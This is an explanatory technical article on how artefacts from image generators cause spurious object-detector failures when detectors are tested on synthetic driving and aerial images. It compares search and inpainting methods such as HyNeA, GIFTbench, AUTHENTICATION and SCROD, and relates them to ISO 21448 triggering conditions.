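# Image-generator artefacts that cause spurious detector failures in synthetic testing

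## Detectors, image generators and spurious failures

An object detector is a program that draws a box around each object it recognises in an image and labels it. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians and vehicles, and analysts run them on aerial photographs. Photographs of rare situations are slow and expensive to collect, so engineers also test detectors on images from a generator, a model that makes or edits pictures. A generator can produce thousands of images of snowy junctions or sofas lying in the road.

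The image generator also introduces faults, some of which make the detector fail. These failures are spurious because they would disappear if the generator rendered the same scene faithfully. A genuine failure would recur on a real photograph of the scene. Engineers want to find the genuine failures, but both kinds appear in the test results as images on which the detector went wrong.

### What counts as an error

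For each object, the detector outputs the coordinates of a rectangle, a class name such as "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers drop the boxes with low scores and compare the rest with reference boxes, which people have usually drawn or checked. The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5, which is the usual threshold. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit for sorting detector errors, counts a predicted box as correct when its class matches the reference and the IoU exceeds 0.5. Each reference box can match at most one prediction.

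A miss is a reference object that no predicted box matches. A false detection is a box around background, which Bolya and colleagues define as an IoU of 0.1 or less with every reference box. A misclassification is a well-placed box with the wrong label. Their toolkit has three other types: a correctly labelled box in the wrong place, a box with both faults, and a duplicate. One mistake can count twice, since a pedestrian labelled as a pole is both a wrong box and an undetected pedestrian. Misses are the hardest to study afterwards because they leave no predicted box to examine. For that reason, *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026), which keeps the same thresholds, excludes them from its box-by-box error estimates.

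All of these counts depend on the reference. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) ran Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text prompt names, on 179 real street photographs with one annotated object each. With the prompt "object" and a low score threshold of 0.1, it found 154 of the objects, missed 25 and drew 1,888 other boxes. The annotators had not marked every object in view, so some of the 1,888 boxes counted as false probably surround real things. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) define an error as a deviation between a model's output and the expected result. For a generated image, the expected result is often only what someone asked the generator to draw.

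### How a generator turns a latent into an image

The two families of image generator most relevant here both start from a latent, an array of random numbers. The random seed determines this array, so changing the seed produces a different image of the same description.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. One turns latents into images, and the other learns to distinguish those images from training photographs. After training, only the first network is used, and it turns a latent into an image in a single pass. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, recounts an early finding that simple arithmetic on GAN latents changes recognisable attributes of the image. A program can therefore produce related images by varying the latent.

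A diffusion model works by removing noise. During training, a program takes a photograph $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ rises, so almost nothing of the photograph remains at the last step. The network learns to predict $\varepsilon$ from the noisy picture and the step number. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise, predicts the noise component, removes a little of it and repeats. A text prompt can steer every step. The original procedure also adds fresh noise along the way. A later variant can omit this, so that the starting noise and the prompt determine the image.

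Many diffusion models do this work on a compressed version of the image. With a compression factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid, and a decoder expands the finished grid to full size. Shirvani reports that many leading systems have since moved to flow matching, which still starts from random numbers but learns a continuous path from noise to image and needs fewer steps.

Engineers often prefer to edit a photograph because most of the scene stays real. Inpainting regenerates a chosen region and leaves the rest unchanged. Mütze and colleagues cropped a 512 by 512 pixel frame around an object on the road, used a diffusion model to replace the object inside an oval mask, and pasted the frame back. Outpainting generates new pixels beyond the border of an image (*OutDreamer*, 2025). The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) notes that researchers often treat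 outpainting as a special form of inpainting. Instruction editing applies a sentence such as "make it winter" to a whole image. No mask confines the change, so a lane marking or a parked car can change along with the weather. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) prompted Imagen 3 to alter one attribute and preserve the others, then used a second model to identify the attributes in the result.

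### Artefacts

An artefact is a feature of a generated image that comes from the way the generator works and not from the scene it depicts. Four kinds recur in detector testing:

- A texture artefact is a surface with the wrong fine structure, such as fur that looks airbrushed or a pattern that stops halfway across a wall.
- A frequency artefact is a regular pattern in the pixels, often too faint to see, that a generator leaves when it enlarges a small array into a full image.
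- A shadow artefact is a shadow that the light in the scene could not cast, or one that fails to meet the object it belongs to.
- An outline artefact is an object boundary with the wrong shape, for instance a car whose edge is wavy or runs into the road.

*Qualitative Failures of Image Generation Models and Their Application in Detecting Deepfakes* (Borji, 2024) catalogued wavy edges, odd proportions and abruptly ending textures in the output of DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which are all old systems now. Such faults have become rarer but still occur. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) points to an airbrushed wolf pelt and mismatched contact shadows under a bicycle.

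Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, showed 450 generated and 149 real images to 50,444 people, whose success at telling them apart depended on the type of artefact, the complexity of the scene and the viewing time. Programs do much better than people. According to *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026), for most generators, a classifier trained to separate the generator's output from real images does so with very high accuracy. Nearly every generated image therefore carries some trace of its origin, but a trace matters for testing only if it is strong enough to change the output of the detector being tested. Below, "serious artefact" means a trace that strong.

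### Triggering conditions

Carmakers look for detector failures partly because a safety standard requires them to analyse what triggers such failures. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, for example when a camera system misreads its surroundings. ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a later system reaction that contributes to either hazardous behaviour or "an inability to prevent or detect and mitigate a reasonably foreseeable ...", such as a driver falling asleep while supposed to be supervising. The standard's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, and it activates a weakness in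 the system's perception. Until someone has established the link between a condition and the system's reaction, the condition is only a "potential triggering condition".

The standard defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes, and a scene as a snapshot of the environment, including the weather, road, signs and other vehicles. A repeating pattern left by an image generator's decoder is not part of that environment, so it cannot be a triggering condition, even if it reliably makes the detector fail.

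A generator artefact can still be listed as a triggering condition under the wrong description. Suppose a detector misses cyclists in generated pictures of wet cobblestones because the generator garbles the cobblestone texture. If the team records "wet cobblestones" as the cause, it will send out a camera car or bar the driving function from old town centres to address a condition that may be harmless. If it retrains the detector on the generated pictures, the failures may stop and the entry will look resolved, even though nothing has changed for cyclists on real streets. Retraining can also do harm. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) warns that artefacts can teach a detector features that do not carry over to real data. ISO 21448 also requires estimates of the remaining risk, which will contain the same error. There is no established procedure for catching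 the error, since Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, found no mature method for identifying triggering conditions systematically.

### Four causes of a failure on a generated image

A detector's failure on generated images is useful when it is caused by a condition that a person could name and that could occur in real photographs. Panev and colleagues tested three designs of vehicle detector, each trained separately on three real datasets, on 5,453 generated aerial images covering nine types of scene. Urban scenes gave below-average results in all nine combinations of design and dataset, and industrial scenes in seven. They then added real photographs of the weak scene types to the training data, and accuracy rose in eight of the nine combinations, by up to 13 percentage points. Adding the same number of randomly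 chosen images instead made two of the three designs worse on most scene types. Real photographs contain no generator artefacts, so it's hard to see why they would fix failures caused by artefacts. The evidence is somewhat indirect, though, because the reported gains come from retesting on the generated images.

Artefacts are a second cause of failures, and they are difficult to rule out after the fact. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) describes driving images generated by the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL, 6.58% of which made a detector miss the main object, misname it or report objects that were not there. Some of the images contained uneven road markings or unnatural objects. In defence of its results, the paper compares 76 images with the starting picture of a car and finds that the failing images did not differ significantly from the others in pixel or perceptual similarity to it. This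 is evidence that the failing images were not grossly unrealistic, but a whole-image score could easily fail to reflect a small fault on the car itself, where it would matter most.

Some apparent detector failures are label errors. Generators do not guarantee label preservation, which means that a generated image still shows the object or road layout it is supposed to show. In the experiment by Mütze and colleagues, some inpaintings produced no object or erased the one that had been there. The team removed these by hand, leaving 3,539 of 3,580 images. Grounding DINO, with the prompt "object", missed 582 of the objects in them. If the other 41 images had stayed in and each had counted as a miss, about one in fifteen misses would have been a label error.

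Labels can also be slightly wrong. Mütze and colleagues found that Grounding DINO scored about as well on inpainted objects as on real ones (0.66 against 0.65) at an IoU threshold of 0.5. On a measure that averages over stricter thresholds, its score fell from 0.55 on real objects to 0.20 on inpainted ones. They suspect a lack of photorealism. Reference boxes that fit the new objects loosely would produce the same drop, and the team had that problem in a companion dataset, where objects came out smaller than their boxes and they had to lower the threshold to 0.1.

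The remaining cause is an adversarial perturbation, a small change, often invisible to people, that somebody computes to make a model err. Guo and colleagues list robustness to such perturbations separately from robustness to natural variation in the input. A perturbation is fitted to a particular model's weaknesses, unlike an artefact, which arises whether or not anyone is testing a detector. It doesn't correspond to a real condition such as fog, glare or a road surface, so it doesn't belong on a list of triggering conditions. It may still matter to a security team, but ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope.

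### The spurious share of failures

Rare artefacts can account for most of the failures in a test. Let $a$ be the share of images with a serious artefact, $f_a$ the detector's failure rate on those images and $f_c$ its failure rate on the rest. Out of $N$ images, $N a f_a$ fail with an artefact and $N(1-a)f_c$ fail without one. Dividing the first number by the total cancels $N$ and gives the spurious share:

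$$\frac{a f_a}{a f_a + (1-a) f_c}$$

Suppose 2% of 10,000 images have an artefact, and a detector fails on 50% of those and 0.5% of the others. It fails on 100 of the 200 images with artefacts and 49 of the 9,800 without. So 100 of the 149 failures, or 67%, are spurious, although 98% of the images had no artefact. The table varies one rate at a time.

| Images with artefact ($a$) | Failure rate with ($f_a$) | Failure rate without ($f_c$) | Failures with / without, per 10,000 images | Spurious share |
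|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 100 / 49 | 67% |
| 2% | 50% | 5% | 100 / 490 | 17% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.1% | 100 / 10 | 91% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.5% | 10 / 50 | 17% |

The share of failures that are spurious falls as the generator improves but rises as the detector improves, because genuine failures become rarer while artefacts keep causing spurious ones. Teams whose detectors are nearly good enough to deploy therefore see the highest share.

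The formula slightly overcounts spurious failures, because it attributes every failure on an image with an artefact to the artefact. If the 200 faulty images were otherwise like the rest, one of them would have failed anyway. The overcount is larger if artefacts are concentrated in crowded or dark scenes, which are hard for a detector even without artefacts. The formula can also undercount, because it leaves out changed labels and assumes that nobody selected the images, whereas a search for failures tends to raise $a$.

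An overall failure rate does not separate spurious failures from genuine ones. If a tenth of the images had serious artefacts and the detector failed on half of those, about three-quarters of the 6.58% failure rate in *AUTHENTICATION* would be spurious. If only one image in a hundred had such artefacts and the detector still failed on half of them, the spurious share would be under 8%.

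## Searching a diffusion model for images that defeat a road-object detector

A good detector handles most generated images correctly, so testers often use a program to search for the ones that defeat it. The program changes the latent, or something else that controls the generator's output, runs the detector on the new image and keeps the changes that made the detector do worse. If the search scores images only by how badly the detector does, it tends to produce artefacts, because damaging the picture is often the easiest way to raise the score.

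### The search objective

Let $G(z)$ be the image that a generator makes from the latent $z$, and let $F(x)$ be a number that rises as the detector does worse on the image $x$, for instance the confidence it loses on a car. The simplest search looks for

$$\max_z \; F(G(z))$$

Nothing in this expression refers to the scene. A car in thick fog and a car-shaped smear get the same score if the detector misses both, and a smear is usually easier to reach. A tester can make damage more expensive by subtracting a fidelity term:

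$$\max_z \; F(G(z)) - \lambda\, D(G(z), x_0)$$

Here $D$ measures how far the image has moved from a reference image $x_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. The choice of $D$ matters because the search will favour whatever kind of change $D$ penalises too little.

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the drift in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, using scores that anyone can check by eye. They adjusted the noise fed to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 diffusion model, to make its pictures brighter. After 50 steps, the prompt "black duck" produced a white duck. In a toy version, they trained a diffusion model to produce points on a ring, then adjusted the noise to bring the points closer to a target outside it. After 1,000 steps, every point had left the ring.

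Tang and colleagues describe two ways such a search can go wrong. Sometimes it exploits a shortcut in the scoring function, and the highest-scoring images look almost the same as the generator's ordinary output. In other cases it finds images unlike those the generator normally produces. In detector testing, a shortcut would be an adversarial perturbation, while abnormal images would tend to contain artefacts.

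The abnormal images come from abnormal starting noise. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from a latent of 16,384 random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Their squares add up to about 16,384, with a standard deviation of only 181, so the latent's length (the square root of that sum) is nearly always within 2% of 128. The network was not trained on starting latents that are much longer or shorter. An all-zero latent, for example, practically never comes up by chance, even though the probability density peaks there, and the network may denoise it badly.

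Tang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for improbable noise. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, found that this is not enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. When they rewarded darkness, the penalised search still produced almost completely black pictures, one of which had lost the white cat that the prompt asked for. A detector would fail on such a picture too. *MIRA* instead penalises change in the images themselves, using for $D$ an estimate of how far the distribution of images from the adjusted noise has moved from the distribution that the original noise would give. On a separate measure of distance from Stable Diffusion 1.5's ordinary output, its images scored 0.063 and those from the earlier method 0.281. This kind of penalty discourages a search from adding artefacts, but it does not remove those that the generator produces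 anyway.

Newer work has found the same drift in other settings. *CoRe* (2026) describes training a video generator against a fixed scoring model. The score rose rapidly, while the videos began to blur around step 15, showed grid-like artefacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), a penalty for leaving the original generator's distribution slowed the drift, but runs with and without the penalty had similar faults once they reached similar scores. More optimisation steps generally bring more failures and worse images, as *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) found with image classifiers.

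### Population search and gradient search

A population search uses the generator and the detector as black boxes. It renders an image from each latent in a set, scores how badly the detector does on each image, and builds the next set from the latents on which the detector does worst. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) applied a search of this type, GIFTbench, to image classifiers. GIFTbench makes new latents by joining the first part of one latent to the last part of another and adding random noise. If a round brings no improvement, it may double the noise variance.

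Mimicry, another population search, uses a GAN. It blends a latent for one object class with a latent for another and searches for a blend that changes the classifier's prediction.

A gradient search uses the internal weights of both networks to calculate how a small change in each adjustable number would alter the score. It then changes all the numbers at once, each in the direction that helps the search. This takes far fewer attempts, but it requires access to the detector's weights, and each attempt takes a lot of computation because the calculation has to run backwards through every denoising step.

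Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, built a gradient search called HyNeA and compared it with GIFTbench on driving scenes. The detector was YOLOv8, a fast and widely used model. Both searches used the same generator, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned on road scenes. HyNeA works as follows:

1. The generator draws a road scene from random noise, a text prompt and a map of where the road, cars and other objects should go. The team kept a scene only if YOLOv8 recognised the requested class in at least one of its five most confident detections.
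2. The program freezes the generator and attaches a trainable copy of some of its layers. The connections to the copy start with zero weights, so at first the copy changes nothing.
3. YOLOv8 processes the finished image. The program computes a loss from its output and adjusts the weights of the copy to reduce that loss.
4. The generator draws the scene again with the adjusted copy, and the cycle repeats until YOLOv8's answer changes or the program runs out of steps.

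The loss includes a fidelity term. With $X_0$ as the starting image, $X$ as the current one, $\hat y_d$ as the detector's class scores for detection $d$ and $t$ as the wrong answer that the tester wants, HyNeA minimises

$$\lVert X - X_0\rVert_F + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5}\mathrm{CE}(\hat y_d, t)$$

The first part is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. CE is cross-entropy, which falls as the detector becomes more confident in $t$. The sum covers only the five most confident detections, because a detector can output thousands, and averaging over all of them would dilute the signal. Weissl and colleagues weighted both parts equally.

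### HyNeA and GIFTbench on driving scenes

The driving experiment used ten test cases per method for each of five object classes, so each failure rate comes from 50 cases. A failure means that the detector's predicted class changed from its prediction on the starting image. The team did not compare the output with human-checked reference boxes, so these rates do not measure misses and false detections in the usual sense.

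They measured how much the images had changed with two standard scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch. For patches $x$ and $y$ with mean brightness $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over patches, and identical images score 1. The multi-scale version, MS-SSIM, repeats the comparison on shrunken copies of the images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images through a trained neural network and measures how much its internal responses differ. Despite its name it is a distance, so identical images score 0.

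| Driving scenes | HyNeA | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Average fall in confidence in the original class | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| MS-SSIM with the starting image | 0.736 | 0.606 |
| LPIPS from the starting image | 0.310 | 0.454 |
| Detector evaluations per test case | 5.7 | 232 |
| Seconds per test case | 113 | 175 |

HyNeA changed the detector's answer every time and altered the images less than GIFTbench did. GIFTbench's failure rate has a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.45, which is the spread an all-or-nothing outcome would give, so about 36 of its 50 images seem to have failed completely and the others not at all.

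How GIFTbench caused detector failures matters more here than how many it found. Weissl and colleagues concluded that it mostly degraded images until they were too unlike the detector's training data for it to work reliably. They judged that HyNeA kept the scene intact and changed only the regions needed to lower the detector's confidence.

They trace GIFTbench's behaviour to its repeatedly adding noise, which increases the latent's variance and so its typical length each time. They count a latent as abnormal if its squared length exceeds the 99th percentile for random noise. With 16,384 numbers, that threshold is only about 1.3% above the typical length, so a total variance increase of 2.6% is enough to take an average latent past it. GIFTbench also clips extreme values, which keeps each number within its original range but distorts the bell curve in another way. The driving searches lasted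 nine rounds on average, by which point a latent was more likely than not to be abnormal under one of GIFTbench's published noise settings. The score includes no penalty for a garbled image, so the search can keep these latents.

A search could greatly increase the spurious share of failures. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a detector fails on 50% of images with a serious artefact and 0.5% of the rest. If a search raises the share of images with such an artefact from 2% to 50%, the spurious share of failures rises from 67% to 99%. An abnormal latent doesn't always produce a serious artefact, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for GIFTbench.

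The comparison has some weaknesses. GIFTbench was designed for classifiers, and the team that adapted it to detection was promoting a rival method. The team based its judgement that GIFTbench degrades the driving images on looking at examples, supported by the similarity scores. The two methods also differ in much more than the fidelity term, including the kind of search and the number of attempts, so the results do not show how much of HyNeA's advantage comes from that term.

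### Human ratings

Human raters judged only the images made to fool ImageNet classifiers, which name the main object in a photograph. They said whether each image still showed the original class and how realistic it looked. Nobody outside the team rated the driving scenes.

| ImageNet images | Label preservation | Realism (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 0.787 | 0.750 |
| GIFTbench | 0.463 | 0.438 |
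| Mimicry | 0.287 | 0.388 |

About a fifth of the judgements for HyNeA did not confirm the original class, compared with over 70% for Mimicry. Many of the apparent failures may therefore have been label errors.

HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large, though it comes from 20 valid responses with only fair agreement among the raters. The GIFTbench score is much less certain because it is based on only four images. GIFTbench supported two of the ten classes, pizza and teddy bear, and the survey had two batches with one image per class in each.

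HyNeA's ratings may also not carry over to road scenes. The ImageNet images came from a newer and better generator, and HyNeA used a much higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment) on the driving scenes. Weissl and colleagues found that higher learning rates made the ImageNet images visibly worse. They chose the rate for driving partly by using FID, which automatically compares sets of generated and real images and had tracked human realism ratings on ImageNet.

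### Triggering conditions or adversarial perturbations

Even if HyNeA's driving images are as realistic as they look, the changes in them could still be adversarial perturbations rather than triggering conditions, because HyNeA computes the changes from the detector's gradients.

The fidelity term does not rule this out and may even encourage it, because it measures how much the pixels change, regardless of whether the change makes sense. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image contains 786,432 values. Changing every one of them by a single brightness level out of 255 incurs the same penalty as switching about 12 of them from black to white. The term therefore penalises a faint pattern spread over the whole picture much less than an added shadow or patch of glare.

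HyNeA has some protection because all of its changes pass through a generator that has learned to draw plausible pictures. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) relied on the same idea in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*. They observed that adversarial attacks and explanations of a classifier's decisions both involve finding the smallest change that flips the answer, and they used a diffusion model to turn attacks into changes that people can understand. HyNeA's images also changed too much (MS-SSIM of 0.736) for the perturbation to be invisible.

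Other work on steering diffusion models suggests that the generator's protection is often too weak. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) adds a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial perturbations, to keep the process from settling on meaningless changes. *Back to the Feature* (2025) reports that guidance from ordinary classifiers often produces adversarial examples, and cites an explanation that attributes this to their noisy gradients. It also notes that with a second classifier, the resulting changes depend partly on that classifier and may no longer reflect the weaknesses of the model under test. HyNeA uses YOLOv8's own gradients without a second model, so it avoids this problem but lacks the second classifier's protection against meaningless changes.

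HyNeA's perfect success rate is also suspicious. It defeated the detector in all 50 driving cases, after about six evaluations on average. It would be surprising if nearly every ordinary road scene were that close to a natural condition that defeats YOLOv8, whereas adversarial perturbations exist for almost any image. On ImageNet, HyNeA also made all three classifiers give the tester's chosen wrong answer every time. Direct control over the classifier's output explains this more easily than a natural change in the scene does.

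None of this is conclusive, since a generator can make a visible, meaningful change that also causes the detector to fail. To settle this, someone would have to describe the changed condition in words, such as "the rear of the car is in shadow", and produce it by other means. Weissl and colleagues name no such condition for the driving failures. Until someone does, it is safer to treat HyNeA's driving images as evidence about the detector's sensitivity than as a list of potential triggering conditions.

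*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) used a diffusion model to generate images that defeat a program that draws road maps from camera images. The research team then drove a Tesla with a 360-degree camera and looked for the same kinds of error in the footage. In difficult conditions such as strong shadows, the program missed some road boundaries, invented others and misclassified road elements. Such errors therefore happen on real roads, though the program may still fail on the generated images for a different reason.

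### Inpainting around a real car

AUTHENTICATION, the pipeline from the research organisation MITRE, also uses the detector's gradients, but it keeps the object and changes the surroundings. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, began with a picture of a car, a truck or a drone. A segmentation program outlined the object, and Stable Diffusion filled in everything outside the outline from a prompt describing, for example, fog, snow, glare or yellow foliage. At each denoising step, the program moved the noise $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increased the detector's loss $\mathcal{L}$:

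$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = \varepsilon + \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_t}\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \varepsilon}$$

Here $z_t$ is the partly denoised latent and $\alpha$ is the step size. The loss rises when the detector gives the object the wrong class or puts its box in the wrong place. The formula has no fidelity term, so only the prompts discourage bad pictures, including a negative prompt that lists terms like "low quality" and "cartoons". The outline protects the object, so artefacts are most likely in the background and where the new background meets the object's edge.

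The resulting failure rate of 6.58% is far below HyNeA's, partly because HyNeA keeps adjusting each image until the detector's output changes. Zarei and colleagues give no failure rate for the same prompts without gradient guidance, so it is unclear how many failures the guidance caused and how many the fog or snow would have caused anyway.

Some of the findings look like genuine triggering conditions. The failing images often had low contrast, obstructed views or autumn foliage, while the images the detector handled correctly tended to have high contrast and bright green foliage. In one common error, the detector classified a car as a truck when a piece of road was visible behind the car's roof. This could well happen on a real hill, but the error could also come from badly drawn pixels along the car's outline.

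The team tried to find the causes of the failures with heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the detector. On average across the three types of error, the maps highlighted the road in 61% of failing car images and an "unnatural object" in 4%. The 4% figure may understate the role of artefacts, because a heat map that highlights the road doesn't show whether the surface is wet or garbled.

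GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that can read images, then turned the maps into written explanations. These tended to report errors that had not happened. On car images without a failure, they correctly left out a type of error only 17% of the time, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a failure is genuine.

### Similarity and realism

Zarei and colleagues compared 76 car images with the starting picture and found an average SSIM of 0.234 and an average LPIPS of 0.640, which means the images were very different from it. This is expected when a program replaces the whole background. A faithful picture of the same car in snow would also have a low SSIM, because snow changes the brightness and texture of most patches.

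High similarity doesn't guarantee realism either. Shaar and colleagues showed eight people untouched photographs and ones that a search had altered to fool classifiers. The search method's images had an average SSIM of about 0.74, but people judged them to be original in only 19% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the untouched photographs.

HyNeA's similarity scores, SSIM and LPIPS, also cannot detect faults that were already in its starting images, which are themselves generated. If a starting image contains a car with a melted wheel, an almost identical image has the same fault and still gets an excellent score. The scores can show only how much a search has added to the faults in its starting image.

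Two other checks in AUTHENTICATION have a similar problem. In one, the team recovered the noise behind a failing image and used it to change a single feature, such as the car's colour or the season. The detector still failed when the car was changed to red or blue. But the editing method is meant to leave everything else unchanged, so a garbled road surface would still be there, and if it caused the original failure, it would probably cause the new one too.

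In the other check, a video generator animated a failing image, and the detector also failed on the resulting frames. The team took this as a sign that the failures would be realistic for video. However, the generator used the failing image as the first frame and was meant to keep later frames consistent with it, so an artefact would tend to persist along with the car. Persistence over time therefore rules out little beyond a one-frame flicker. Neither check is independent, because both start from the image whose realism is in doubt. A more informative test would generate the same scene again from a new random seed, without the detector's gradients.

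*ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserted obstacles into driving images and found that driving models often failed to brake. The paper considers whether the models had failed to recognise the imperfectly rendered objects. An ordinary detector found the inserted object in 99.3% of the images where it was visible, and some of the driving models also failed to brake for real stationary vehicles. The second result doesn't depend on inserted objects, so it is much stronger evidence than a recoloured copy would be.

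### Keeping latents near their average

Another way to limit artefacts is to restrict where the search may go. In StyleGAN, a family of GANs, a technique called truncation pulls each latent $w$ towards the average latent $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

Setting $\psi = 1$ leaves the latent unchanged, and setting $\psi = 0.6$ moves it 40% of the way to the average. The generator was trained on more examples near the average, so its images there are usually cleaner.

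In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) measured the effect on small image classifiers. They blended latents from two classes until the classifier changed its answer, and collected 25 of the resulting images for each setting. Two people judged whether each image was still a valid example of its original class.

| Dataset | Valid, no truncation | Valid, $\psi = 0.6$ | Valid, $\psi = 0.5$ | Variety (LPIPS), no truncation → $\psi = 0.6$ |
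|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 44% | 80% | 68% | 0.194 → 0.152 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 92% | 96% | 100% | 0.240 → 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 52% | 68% | 64% | 0.424 → 0.383 |

Without truncation, more than half of the apparent failures on MNIST were not valid digits of the original class. Moderate truncation reduced that to a fifth. With 25 images per setting, the MNIST improvement of nine images is unlikely to be due to chance. The CIFAR-10 improvement of four images could easily be due to chance, and Fashion MNIST had little room to improve.

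Merabishvili and colleagues also tried choosing $\psi$ separately for each latent, lowering it only until the image became acceptable. On MNIST, this produced 15 valid failures from 161 random seeds, whereas a fixed $\psi$ of 0.6 produced 20 from 455. A smaller share of the images were valid (60%), but the images were more varied.

The method does not transfer directly to diffusion models, because the average of their starting noise is an all-zero latent, one of the abnormal inputs that Tang and colleagues warned about. Pulling the noise towards it would make the problem worse. The closest equivalent is to keep the statistics of the noise normal. *InpaintSLat* (2026), a method for filling in parts of 3D objects, does this by penalising changes in the mean, spread, skewness and kurtosis of the noise. Without the penalty, the newly generated part became more distorted with more optimisation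 steps. However, Zhai and colleagues showed that normal-looking noise does not guarantee that an image stays close to the original.

Truncation also reduces variety on all three datasets, as the last column of the table shows. This matters more for road testing than for handwritten digits, because testers use generators largely for rare scenes, such as a sofa in the road or a cyclist in heavy snow, and images near the average show common things in common arrangements. A search confined to the middle of the latent space would probably produce fewer artefacts, but also fewer of these rare scenes.

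## Cars with faulty outlines in generated street scenes

A tester can describe a rare scene, such as a purple coupé in fog seen almost from behind, and have a program assemble it instead of searching a generator's latents for one. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) built such a program, described in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*. Because the program places the car, nobody has to draw the reference box by hand. But a generator then generates the street around the car and can change the car's outline, so that the reference box no longer fits.

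### From a cut-out car to a street scene

SCROD stands for segment, control, rotate, outpaint and detect. It builds a picture in five steps:

1. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a program that outlines objects, cuts a car out of a photograph taken from the side.
2. An edge detector reduces the car to a line drawing, and a diffusion model paints a new car over the lines in the requested colour. An add-on called ControlNet makes the model follow the lines.
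3. SAM cuts out the painted car, and another diffusion model, Zero-1-to-3, redraws it from the requested angle. It works from one view, so it has to invent the parts of the car that the view does not show.
4. The program shrinks the car and moves it into position.
5. An inpainting model fills the blank area around the car from a text prompt, such as "sports car is driving on snowy street".

Artefacts can enter at steps 2, 3 and 5, where a model generates pixels. The finished picture then goes to the detector.

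SCROD could place only one car, in the centre. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, extended it to several cars, so that one can partly hide another. Their program, BEV2EGO, arranges cars on an overhead plan of a crossroads, then calculates where each would appear to a camera on the road and from what angle the camera would see it. The outpainting model also receives a map showing where the road should go.

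### How outpainting changes a car

Inpainting models learn to fill gaps in pictures, so they often continue whatever borders the gap. If the gap surrounds a car, the model may lengthen the car. *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models* (Eshratifar, Soares and colleagues, 2024) calls this "object expansion" and shows a bench that had become a bed. On photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2.0 enlarged objects by an average of 12% of the image area. At that average, an object that filled a fifth of the picture would grow by 60%. A ControlNet that received the object's outline reduced the average to 4%.

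If the generator enlarges a car, the IoU between the detected box and the old reference box falls even when the detector is perfect. Suppose the car grows by 20% in both length and height, and the detector draws an exact box around it. The reference box fits inside the new one and covers 1/1.44 of it, so the IoU is 0.69. The detection counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but as a failure at 0.7. If the box more than doubles in area, the detection fails at 0.5 too.

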